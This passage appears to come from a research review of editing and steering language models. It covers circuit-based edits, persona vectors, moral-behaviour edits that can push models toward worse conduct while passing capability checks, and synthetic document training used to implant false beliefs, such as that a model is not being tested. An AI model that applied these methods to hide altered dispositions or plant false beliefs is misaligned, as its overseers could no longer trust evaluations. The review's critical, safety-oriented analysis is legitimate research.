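### Why editing one pattern disturbs another

Lei and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's circuits. A circuit here is the set of connections between a model's components that matter most for a particular output. To find one, they run the model on an instance and on a corrupted version of it, and estimate how much the correct label's log-probability would change if a single connection carried its corrupted signal:

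effect(e) ≈ gradient at e · (corrupted signal − clean signal)

The gradient can be used to estimate this drop for every connection without testing each one separately. A large drop means the connection matters. The researchers average the drops over several instances so that features of the pattern count for more than words specific to one instance, such as "aneurysm". They then keep the connections with the highest averages.

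They then fine-tuned the model on one pattern and measured how much its accuracy changed on another. The more the two patterns' circuits overlapped, the larger the change tended to be. The researchers call this the Circuit-Interference Law and say interference is proportional to overlap. That claim is too strong for their evidence, which is a correlation in a 3-billion-parameter model. Their measure of interference also ignores the sign of the change, so it counts an improvement on the other pattern as interference.

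This is consistent with *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which found that tracing poorly predicts whether an edit will succeed at a given layer. Circuits could still help predict which other answers an edit will disturb.

### Reshaping circuits before the edit

The method, REdit, changes the model's circuits before making the edit. It represents each circuit as a vector w of connection weights, scaled to length one, and trains the model to reduce this loss:

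L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(wᵢ·wᵢ⁺/τ) / (exp(wᵢ·wᵢ⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(wᵢ·wⱼ/τ)) ]

Here wᵢ⁺ comes from other instances of the same pattern, each wⱼ comes from a different pattern, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 1, two sets of instances of one pattern have a similarity of 0.9, and the only other pattern has a similarity of 0.8 to the first set. The loss is then about 0.64, and it falls to about 0.37 if training lowers the second similarity to 0.1. Training therefore makes the circuits of one pattern more similar to each other and less similar to those of other patterns.

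Changing circuits in this way could damage reasoning that already works, so REdit adds two protections. One penalises changes to the model's predictions on questions it already answers correctly. The other removes part of each update that would affect the model's performance on the training instances. After the reshaping, an ordinary LoRA edit makes the correction.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on logic problems at three levels of difficulty. Each cell gives generality first and then locality.

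| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7 / – | 53.2 / – | 45.1 / – |
| LoRA | 63.8 / 84.9 | 58.4 / 91.5 | 50.1 / 92.3 |
| ROME | 67.8 / 89.8 | 61.3 / 93.1 | 51.5 / 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 / 87.0 | 58.8 / 93.3 | 54.2 / 92.2 |
| REdit | 74.1 / 94.3 | 64.8 / 94.3 | 55.0 / 94.4 |

REdit has a clear advantage on the easiest problems, but at level 3 its lead over AlphaEdit in generality is only 0.8 points, which is within the reported spread of 1.6. Even at level 1, edited models still mislabeled about a quarter of the other instances, so the edits made the right inference more likely but not reliable. ROME had a much lower success rate than the other methods on the edited instances. Lei and colleagues attribute this to reasoning being spread beyond the middle feed-forward blocks.

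The comparison favours REdit in one respect, because its reshaping stage uses many instances with their correct labels, while the LoRA baseline gets only the instance to be edited. Some of the improvement might come from this extra training. The researchers partly addressed this by reshaping the model with 20% to 80% of the patterns and editing the rest. REdit still did better than LoRA without reshaping, so the benefit isn't limited to patterns it had trained on. Giving LoRA the same instances would show how much the circuits themselves contribute.

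REdit also beat the other methods on templated math word problems, although every method did worse on them than on logic. The logic experiments only require the model to produce a label, so they don't show whether it would avoid the same fallacy while writing a medical report.

### Keeping procedures outside the weights

A procedure stored as text is easy to read, correct and delete, and its steps stay in order with their conditions attached. Retrieving it when needed also avoids the damage that repeated weight edits cause.

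*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that retrieved steps help. Its system, Reasoning Memory, works with models that write out their reasoning before answering.

1. A language model breaks existing solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems into small questions, and writes a short procedure for each. This produced about 32 million pairs, with procedures averaging 208 tokens.
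2. When a new problem arrives, the system starts the model's reasoning with a sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem. The model completes it with a search query.
3. The system finds the stored questions closest to the query and inserts one procedure into the reasoning as a hint. It repeats this with other procedures in separate attempts.
4. It discards procedures that tend to lead to long reasoning, and keeps the shortest attempts, on the assumption that a model reasons for longer when it is unsure.

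Choosing short attempts can improve accuracy without retrieval, so Wu and colleagues included that as a baseline. Without retrieval, accuracy averaged 50.0% over three models and six benchmarks, and 54.9% when the system chose the shortest of 30 attempts. With retrieved procedures and the same number of attempts, it averaged 59.8%, which the paper reports as relative increases of 19.5% and 8.9% over those two results. About half of the improvement from 50.0% to 59.8% therefore comes from making extra attempts and selecting among them.

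The form of the retrieved text matters too. Ordinary documents, whole solutions and small collections of reasoning templates did not help consistently and often made the models worse. Retrieving a summary of the full solution instead of procedures for its parts lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 44.9% to 43.1%.

In an older study, *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) found less benefit from procedures. They gave models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 either the facts needed for a question or a step-by-step plan. Facts helped more on 10 of 13 datasets, and plans helped more mainly on simple arithmetic. They suspect the models couldn't follow plans for harder problems. Newer models trained to reason may follow such plans better, but Reasoning Memory also tries several procedures and filters the results, so the models may not account for all of the difference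 between the two studies.

The main limit of Reasoning Memory for editing is that its procedures add to what the model knows, and the benchmarks don't test whether the model can abandon a method it already uses. In ScEdit, where the new fact conflicted with the model's knowledge, putting the fact in the prompt produced less internally consistent plans than ROME did (6.05 out of 7, compared with 6.57). A company that changes its refund procedure would need to test whether the model follows the retrieved procedure instead of the familiar one, especially when a customer's question resembles the old cases.

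The system also depends on having relevant procedures stored. Its collection covers the same subjects as the benchmarks. The source data was filtered to remove test questions, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out overfitting to the benchmarks.

### How models acquire procedures

A person's birthplace may appear in only a few training documents, whereas a method for solving equations appears in many worked examples. If models draw on many more documents to learn a procedure than to learn a fact, an edit based on one prompt and one target would be a poor way to change a procedure.

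The evidence on how many documents lie behind each skill is indirect. Chang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues only for the claim that procedural text in pretraining improves reasoning. Chang and colleagues also collected 351,000 procedures from web pages and used a language model to check whether a model's instructions contained a critical failure, such as leaving out the 30-day wait in an apartment sale. Heavily contaminating a 7-billion-parameter model's training data with the test material raised its score by only 3 points, while reinforcement learning on other procedures raised the scores of three models by more than 10 points.

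This fits the idea that practice on many procedures matters more than having seen a particular one. But the two experiments used different kinds of training. The scoring also accepts any set of steps that works, so memorising one version may bring little advantage. There was no matching experiment with facts.

In Reasoning Memory, a store containing only procedures from coding problems helped more than one containing only procedures from mathematics, even on a mathematics competition. Some procedures, such as checking cases one by one, seem useful across subjects, so a model could learn them from very different documents. However, this experiment measured retrieval, not training.

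If procedural knowledge comes from many documents, an edit should probably include varied examples of the new procedure, along with cases where the old one still applies. The knowledge could still be concentrated in a small part of the weights, since many documents can strengthen the same connections. To test whether the number of documents affects editing, researchers could train a small model from scratch, vary how many documents teach each fact and each procedure, and compare how hard they are to edit.

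## Changing dispositions such as personality and moral judgement

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations. Suppose a company wants its assistant to point out mistakes even when the user seems sure. This tendency has no subject and no single correct answer, and it applies to conversations about tax as much as chess. An editing method still needs a prompt and a target, so someone has to pick a specific situation and write what the model should say in it.

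An edit to a disposition should change the model's behaviour across subjects, whereas an edit to a fact has usually gone wrong if it spreads to other subjects. For example, an edit that makes the model correct a user about tax succeeds only if the model also corrects users about chess. Researchers have tried to edit opinions, moral verdicts and actions. Some of their benchmarks count a change that spreads as a success, and others count it as a failure.

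### Opinions that express a trait

People show their personality partly through their opinions, so Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, edited models' opinions on particular topics. Their benchmark, PersonalityEdit, has 2,000 topics, such as Coldplay and the French town of Arras. Each edit request names a topic and one of three traits: extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood). The researchers chose these three from the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality dimensions in psychology, because they show clearly in a short opinion and are easy to tell apart.

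GPT-4 wrote the target opinions, which average about 42 tokens. In the opinions about Arras, the extraverted speaker recommends a visit for its history and culture, while the neurotic speaker doubts that beautiful places bring happiness.

Mao and colleagues measured edit success, which is the probability the edited model assigns to the prepared opinion, and drawdown, which is how much the edit disturbs the model's responses on other topics. But a model can assign a high probability to a text it would never write, so they also had the edited model write an opinion and trained a classifier to identify which of the three traits it expressed. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat.

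| Method | Edit success on prepared opinions | Drawdown on other topics | Written opinions with the target trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 48.6 | 0.8 | 29.8% |
| SERAC | 51.7 | 0.2 | – |
| Instruction in the prompt | 35.3 | 23.8 | 68.5% |
| IKE | 45.8 | 14.1 | 72.0% |

The two trained editors, MEND and SERAC, did best on the prepared opinions and worst on those the models had to write. SERAC's small separate model could not write complete sentences, so it has no score in the last column. Even after its incoherent text was removed, MEND scored 29.8%, no better than picking one of three traits at random.

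IKE, which puts worked examples in the prompt, was best at getting models to express the trait. It scored about the same on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (71.0% and 71.5%). On this measure, the gap between IKE and a plain instruction widened from 3.5 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest, although Mao and colleagues write that the gap narrows as models grow.

The classifier learned the traits from GPT-4's texts, so a high score means an opinion resembles GPT-4's portrayal of a neurotic or extraverted person. It doesn't measure whether people would recognise the trait.

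The drawdown score is a bigger problem because it penalises an edit that makes the model neurotic about every topic. An edit with a perfect score leaves the model gloomy about Arras and cheerful about every other town. This is useful for changing one opinion, but a change in personality should affect the model's responses across many topics.

### Moral verdicts as single words

*CounterMoral* brings moral judgement even closer to the form of a triple. Each of its roughly 1,200 main edits consists of an action, a verb and a judgement, such as "Confessing to a mistake" + "demonstrates" + "accountability". The edit replaces the judgement with an unusual one, here "self-incrimination". GPT-4 wrote 300 of these edits for each of four approaches to ethics:

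- deontology, which judges actions by moral rules
- utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on everyone's well-being
- virtue ethics, which looks at the character they reveal
- care ethics, which looks at relationships and the needs of others

The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and tested it on the original prompt, on ten versions with the action reworded, and on ten with the verb reworded. The scores below are averages over the four approaches, and a perfect score is 1.

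| Method | Original prompt | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The researchers took ROME's key from the last token of the action, so the key changes when the action is reworded but not when the verb is. This explains ROME's two scores for rewording. MEMIT showed the same pattern with 300 simultaneous edits, scoring 0.80 for reworded verbs and 0.26 for reworded actions. In a smaller test on 30 broad actions for each approach, ROME did better with reworded actions on Llama 2 7B (0.47) than on GPT-2 XL (0.30), so part of the weakness may be due to the older model.

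The experiment doesn't show that moral reasoning is more widely distributed in a model than facts are, though the researchers suggest LoRA's lead could mean this. Yan and colleagues found that ROME also has trouble with facts when the subject appears under another name, so the same failure with actions doesn't require an explanation specific to morality.

When a prompt described a different action, the edits changed the probability of the tested judgement by less than 0.003 on average with every method. This suggests that the edits left neighbouring judgements almost untouched, but the change could also be this small because the probability was tiny to begin with. A separate check supports the second explanation. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave almost the same probability to the usual and unusual judgements in care ethics and virtue ethics, so there was no clear preference for an edit to overturn.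 The researchers call their locality test limited.

Some of these edits also seem unrelated to morality. One utilitarian edit replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as what funding wildlife conservation protects. Funding can protect both, and a person could accept either claim without changing any moral view. None of the edits switches a model from one approach to moral judgement to another, for example by making it weigh consequences where it used to apply a rule. The benchmark measures how well an edit associates a new word with a description of an action.

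### Choosing an action in a scenario

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, edit whole scenarios, an approach they call Behavior Editing. They write each request as a triple whose object changes:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

An edit can target the model's behaviour or its judgement. When it targets behaviour, s is a scenario and o is what the model would do. In one scenario, students discuss who contributed what to a group project, and the model can either share the credit or exaggerate its own part. When the edit targets judgement, s is an action and o is the verdict on it. Either kind of edit can push the model towards better or worse conduct.

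BehaviorBench has 1,001 scenarios from existing datasets, arranged in three tiers. The first covers everyday social norms, the second clear moral decisions, and the third dilemmas on which people disagree. The model has to choose an action in only 201 scenarios and gives a verdict in the rest.

The researchers tested nine models with open weights. ROME and a form of fine-tuning reliably changed the answer to the edited scenario in both directions, while a simple instruction in the prompt did so less consistently. They could use only the prompt on 20 proprietary models. Instructions to behave well were much more effective on these models than instructions to behave badly, which newer models resisted better.

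Huang and colleagues then found that a single edit also changed the model's accuracy on other scenarios in all three tiers, which they describe as a shift in its global moral alignment. Answers about justice and virtue changed most, and those about moral rules least.

This is the closest that any of the three benchmarks comes to changing a disposition, but the edits may only make the model favour one verdict. Many of the scenarios ask for one of two verdicts, which the researchers balanced, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. If an edit to one scenario makes the word "acceptable" more likely everywhere, accuracy falls towards 50% without any change in moral outlook. A rise in accuracy after an edit towards good conduct is better evidence of a changed disposition, because a preference for one word can't produce it on balanced questions. Counting how often the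 edited model gives each verdict would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The spread also conflicts with the paper's own definition of a good edit, which requires every output outside the edited scenario to stay the same. By that definition, the global shift is a large locality failure.

The researchers checked the general abilities of Llama 3 8B with four tests of knowledge and reasoning. No edit lowered the average score by more than 1.2 percentage points, so they conclude that such edits are hard to detect. The mathematics test adds little support for this conclusion, because the unedited model scored 99.6% on it, which is suspiciously high for a model of that size. None of the four tests measures conduct, which the edits changed.

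### Editing away harmful replies

Detoxification, which makes a model less likely to write harmful or abusive text, is an older case where an edit has to generalise to new requests, because nobody can list every harmful request in advance. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang et al., 2024) introduced a method called DINM. It finds the layer where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request differ most, and trains that layer to favour the safe reply.

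Choosing the layer by contrasting two replies departs from methods like ROME, which start from a subject, and resembles the idea behind steering vectors.

Later work has focused more on the opposite risk. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) found in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* that one ROME edit often made Llama 2 7B Chat give more unethical replies to other questions on the same topic. The answers they inserted were themselves harmful, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary factual edits have this effect.

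### A direction instead of a target

A steering vector strengthens or weakens a tendency without needing a single target answer. It is a direction added to the model's hidden states while the model runs. When the direction comes from a description of a character trait, researchers call it a persona vector, a term Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes how to compute one.

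1. Write instructions that ask the model to show the trait, and others that ask it to avoid the trait. For politeness, these might be "be courteous" and "be curt".
2. Have the model answer the same kinds of questions under both sets of instructions.
3. At a chosen layer, average the hidden states over all the tokens of each reply, and then over all the replies of each kind.
4. Subtract one average from the other:

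v = average h (replies with the trait) − average h (replies without it)

To steer the model, one removes the instructions and adds the vector to the hidden state at that layer for every token:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose the polite replies average (3, 1) and the curt ones average (1, 1), so v = (2, 0). If α is 1.5, adding αv changes a hidden state of (1.5, 4) to (4.5, 4). The second coordinate stays the same because its average is the same for polite and curt replies.

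Developers can also use the same vector to monitor a model without changing it. The projection of h onto v, which is h · v divided by the length of v, measures how far a hidden state lies in the direction of the trait. In the example, the projection is 1.5, compared with 3 for the average polite reply and 1 for the average curt one, so this reply is closer to the curt average. A developer could track the projection during a conversation and examine the replies more closely when it changes.

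The method's weakness is that v contains every average difference between the two sets of replies. If the curt replies are also shorter, adding v to make the model more polite will also tend to make its replies longer.

### Steering compared with prompting

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they made a vector from 200 example replies and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then rated the steered replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The paper compares steering with an instruction in the prompt. It describes fine-tuning as a third method but gives no results for it.

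| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits (the Big Five) | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, formatting habits, gave very mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing but often failed with capital letters.

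Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes how a model speaks but can't supply knowledge. Imitating Marie Curie requires facts about her life, and a single direction doesn't elicit these the way her name in the prompt does. This plausibly explains the last two rows. However, in another experiment in the same paper, which varied the steering strength, character types and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results, so the ranking of categories is uncertain.

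The harm to the text is clearer. Steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. As steering strength increased, the trait became more visible up to a moderate level and then less visible, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. The averages cover all trials, so they may overstate the damage at a carefully chosen strength.

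This damage also affects how to interpret the scores for misaligned behaviour. The largest gain over prompting, more than 60 points, was for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. A model that no longer responds to the question will often write untrue things, which a judge could count as hallucination. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the trait's direction.

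The distance between the two sets of examples used to make a steering vector did not predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.05), so there is little reason to look for extreme examples. Using more examples helped, because the resulting vectors could be applied at higher strengths before the text degraded. However, Bas and Novak illustrate this with only one behaviour, the vegan character.

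### Traits that resist steering

Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b to find which traits a model already shows, which steering can induce, and which are hard to induce. They used steering strengths from 0 to 2.5, and a language model rated each reply from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits by their score without steering and their average gain at full strength.

- A trait is natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points.
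- It is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10.
- It is intractable if it starts below 70 and gains less, or if the method can't produce a usable vector.

| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General character (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
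| Primary-school teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The count for gpt-oss-20b omits one general trait because the model refused to write the examples needed for that trait's vector. A vector later obtained from a modified version of the model had a substantial effect on the original, so another procedure can work for a trait when the standard one fails.

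Steering had the most effect on exaggerated or undesirable traits, such as hyperbole, flattery and rudeness, and hardly changed helpful ones, such as patience and curiosity. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked 7 of the 17 therapist traits as desirable. Six of these seven were natural in both models, while none of the ten undesirable traits were. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that training has already made the desirable traits the default, and that steering mostly brings out departures from them.

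The scale explains part of this pattern. A trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points, so it will count as natural however strongly the vector acts on it. The test also measures only whether steering can strengthen a trait. Someone who wants a less accommodating assistant needs to know whether a negative α weakens a default, but the researchers did not test negative strengths systematically.

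The differences between the two models are harder to interpret. Personality traits that were easy to change in Qwen3-8B were often hard to change in gpt-oss-20b, but the models differ in size, family and training. Gpt-oss-20b also rated all the replies, including its own. Its ratings followed the same trends as GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on three traits, which is reassuring, but those three are a small part of the list.

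A personality usually involves more than one trait, so Zeng and colleagues also added vectors in pairs, using all 171 pairs of general traits on Qwen3-8B. In 64 pairs both traits remained visible, in 67 one trait crowded out the other, and in 40 both faded by more than 20 points. All 40 failures involved two steerable traits. This makes sense, since a natural trait is present even without its vector and so has less room to fade. But it is a problem for building a character out of several unusual traits, because a third of the 120 pairs of steerable traits failed this way.

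### Training the direction into the weights

A steering vector works only while it is being added to the model's hidden states. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector during training instead, so the finished model shows the behaviour without it.

For each training question, the model writes a group of answers at different steering strengths, for example from −0.3 to 0.3. Each answer receives a reward:

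reward = correctness + c × steering strength

The constant c sets how much the reward depends on the behaviour relative to correctness. With c = 1, a correct answer steered at 0.3 gets a reward of 1.3, a correct one steered at −0.3 gets 0.7, and a wrong one steered at 0.3 gets 0.3. Reinforcement learning then makes the unsteered model more likely to write the answers whose rewards were above the group's average.

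Steering is used because a reward for expert-level explanations has nothing to reinforce if the model almost never gives them. With the steering vector, some of the answers in each group will lean towards such explanations.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B and MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam. Another language model rated how expert the explanations were. The rating rose from 26.3 to 64.3 when the goal was expert explanations and fell to 12.4 when the goal was elementary ones. Rewarding the rating directly, without steering, moved it only to 30.6 for the expert goal and 25.8 for the elementary one. Exam accuracy rose from 44.0% to about 75% for both goals, but the training also rewarded correct answers, so the gain can't all be attributed to the vector.

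Expertise and length are matters of style, but one experiment tested behavior close to that of an assistant that points out mistakes. The questions in it included misleading claims from the user. The original model answered correctly 23.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the trained model.

The bonus depends on the strength of the vector, not on whether the answer shows the behaviour. If the vector for independence also represents rudeness, training will reward rudeness just as much. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the vector.

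### Edits and vectors side by side

None of these studies applies ROME and a steering vector to the same trait, so a comparison has to draw on separate experiments.

| | Weight edit, such as ROME | Steering vector | Vector trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts until later edits or training overwrite it | Lasts while a program adds it | Lasts until later training overwrites it |
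| Precision | Strongest where the wording matches the edited prompt | Acts on every token of every reply | Acts on replies in general |
| Side effects | Can shift answers to other moral questions | Can make replies irrelevant or incoherent | Carries over whatever else the vector contains |
| Reversal | Subtract the stored update or reload the old weights | Stop adding it | Reload the old weights |

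Steering vectors have an advantage for changes that are temporary or differ between users, because a developer can adjust or remove the vector in the middle of a conversation. A LoRA edit is also easy to remove. Bas and Novak mention a 2025 method by Lee and colleagues that makes steering more selective by adding the vector only in certain contexts.

Neither changing the weights nor steering the hidden states clearly outperforms prompting. In the personality tests, prompting came within three points of steering and kept the replies far more relevant. In PersonalityEdit, prompt-based methods were best at getting the model to express the trait. Changing the weights or hidden states makes most sense when an instruction fails, when users might persuade the model to ignore it, or when the change has to last without a prompt. Another option is to train the model on many documents that describe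 the disposition.

### Does a different answer show a different disposition?

Most of these tests consist of questions about what a model thinks or would do. Editing can teach a model to answer that it would share the credit for a group project, but the model might still exaggerate its own part when it writes the project report. Huang and colleagues describe their models as agents, but BehaviorBench tests them on text alone, mostly through questions about scenarios.

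The tests of persona vectors are somewhat better in this respect, because a judge looks for the trait in replies to ordinary questions. A sarcastic answer to a question about a lost wallet shows sarcasm directly, however the model might describe itself. But each test covers only a single reply, and a caricature can score highly, since an automatic judge may recognise an exaggerated trait more easily than a realistic one.

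A disposition should also survive a long conversation, but an induced one may not always do so. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sandhan and colleagues in which a hostile conversation history shifted a model's assigned persona. They also cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, which found a direction in the hidden states for the default assistant character and used it to study how models resist drifting from that character. Both findings are reasons to measure a trait at several points in a conversation, including after someone has tried to change it.

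The test with misleading claims is the most convincing one here, because it measures what the model does under pressure. But the user's claim in that test is always misleading, so a model that had learned to ignore users altogether would do as well as one that had learned to judge their claims. The company with the overly agreeable assistant would want to avoid a model that ignores users.

A fuller test for that company could work as follows.

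- Give the assistant real tasks, such as checking a tax return or reviewing a chess game, in which the user makes a confident mistake. Don't ask the assistant how it would handle mistakes.
- Include an equal number of cases where the user is confident and right, and count unnecessary corrections as failures.
- Use subjects that played no part in the edit or the steering vector.
- Have the user object to the correction, and check whether the assistant keeps to it over the next ten or twenty turns.
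- Run the same cases with a plain instruction in the prompt, to see whether the edit was worth making.

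## Training on many synthetic documents instead of making one edit

A language model learns most of what it knows from many different texts, whereas an edit usually gives it one prompt and one right answer. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes thousands of documents that treat a claim as true, and the model being edited then trains on them as ordinary text.

Safety researchers mostly use the method to implant false claims. For example, they can train a model on the claim that nobody is testing it and see how it behaves. The same procedure could teach a model something true. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, uses the method often, according to *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*.

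### From a claim to a training set

*Believe It or Not* describes a typical version of this method. One of the false claims in its synthetic documents is that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

1. Describe a world in which the claim holds. The description runs to several paragraphs and includes background, reasons and consequences.
2. Generate documents. A language model lists kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then thinks of ideas for each kind and writes them out. A bakery's oven manual, for example, could mention 450°F without arguing for it.
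3. Revise them. The language model criticises each document and rewrites it to be more consistent and direct. One round of revision helped, but a second did not.
4. Fine-tune. The researchers used LoRA to train on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. Test the model on questions and tasks that look different from the documents.

The description in step 1, like the event descriptions in *EVEDIT*, can settle questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether the length of a year would change if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

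The training loss is the ordinary one for predicting text:

L = −Σ over documents Σ over tokens t log P(token t | earlier tokens in the document)

This formula doesn't specify a subject token, a layer or a single target. "450°F" appears after many different openings, and the model also has to predict the sentences that follow from it. Gradient descent determines which of the trainable weights change. Varied documents should also make the model rely less on context than training on one passage would, because the text before the claim varies.

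Training on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each requires generating 20 million tokens of text per claim. This cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, not counting the training. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as generating more. But for one very implausible claim, acceptance fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000 documents repeated for the same number of training steps.

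### What the documents need

To find out which qualities matter, the researchers began with poor documents that contradicted the description in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them with different aims. Making the documents consistent with the description and stating its content more directly both helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less.

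Credible sources made no clear difference either. Models learned about equally well from documents that mentioned well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Even when every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the warning weakened belief in only the least plausible claims.

Variety in the documents mattered for only some of the tests. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, the documents were just paraphrases of the description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in indirect reasoning. This may help explain why adding a few paraphrases of a passage did not help in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

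### How deep the belief goes

"Belief" here means that a model behaves as if a claim were true. *Believe It or Not* measures its depth in three ways.

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in distant contexts? The tests include writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the claim when told to doubt what it has learned, when asked to find errors in a text that states the claim, or after a four-turn debate with another model?
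- **Internal resemblance.** Do the hidden states for the claim look like those for true statements?

The researchers implanted 24 claims of four kinds, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Dated after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| A false version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
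| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared document training with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). They had another model judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and left out ambiguous answers.

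| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks and indirect reasoning | Mostly used the claim | Mostly failed | Mostly used the claim |
| Challenges and debate | Often gave it up | Mostly failed | Mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims |

One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. When told to answer from common sense and first principles, the prompted model correctly answered that the amendment had failed. The document-trained model still answered that it had passed, and in a debate it supported this answer with details from the description.

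AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to split each description into small edits, as Ren and colleagues did with events. An edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the missing context makes the key vector noisier. Generating more versions of each edit did not consistently help. The result therefore shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a detailed story, but it is weaker evidence about how well AlphaEdit can change a single fact.

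Document training was least reliable for egregious claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success on most measures, so someone planning an edit could check this probability before generating the documents.

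The good results for claims about recent events need some caution. The researchers chose surprising real events and implanted the claim that each had not happened, so the original model already agreed with many of these claims.

### Is the claim held or only repeated?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that training a model on documents doesn't guarantee that it believes the claim they make. Researchers still have to check, as they would with any other belief. The model might be playing a role, or might believe the claim only in some contexts, as the gravity example shows.

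*Believe It or Not* compares belief with pretence in several experiments. When the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true, it answered ordinary questions as if it were, but often dropped the pretence when a false answer could cause real harm. In the same situations, the models trained on synthetic documents kept subtle errors and false versions of earlier events much more often. This is fairly good evidence that they were not just pretending.

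Training can also accidentally teach a model to only pretend that a claim is true. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false claim and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer acted on the claim. Training data for an edit should therefore present the new content as true, not as a pretence.

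To test whether the model represents implanted claims internally as it does true ones, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to separate true statements from false ones. The probe usually classified claims learned from the synthetic documents as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the claims were egregious. But it did the same for claims supplied in a prompt, which the model often abandoned under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

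A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. New probes learned to separate true from false on these and 20 other facts, always leaving out the one they would be tested on. They detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those dated after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting the falsehoods doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have picked up traces of this.

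Although the document-trained models resisted argument, they often gave up the false claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. A search result that supported a falsehood swayed the original model just as easily. Models seem to defer to search results in general, so a document-trained assistant with web search may revert to the old claim when it finds an outdated page.

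### One model for many claims

Ordinary document training needs a new training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by teaching one model to accept whatever claim appears in a marked field of its system prompt.

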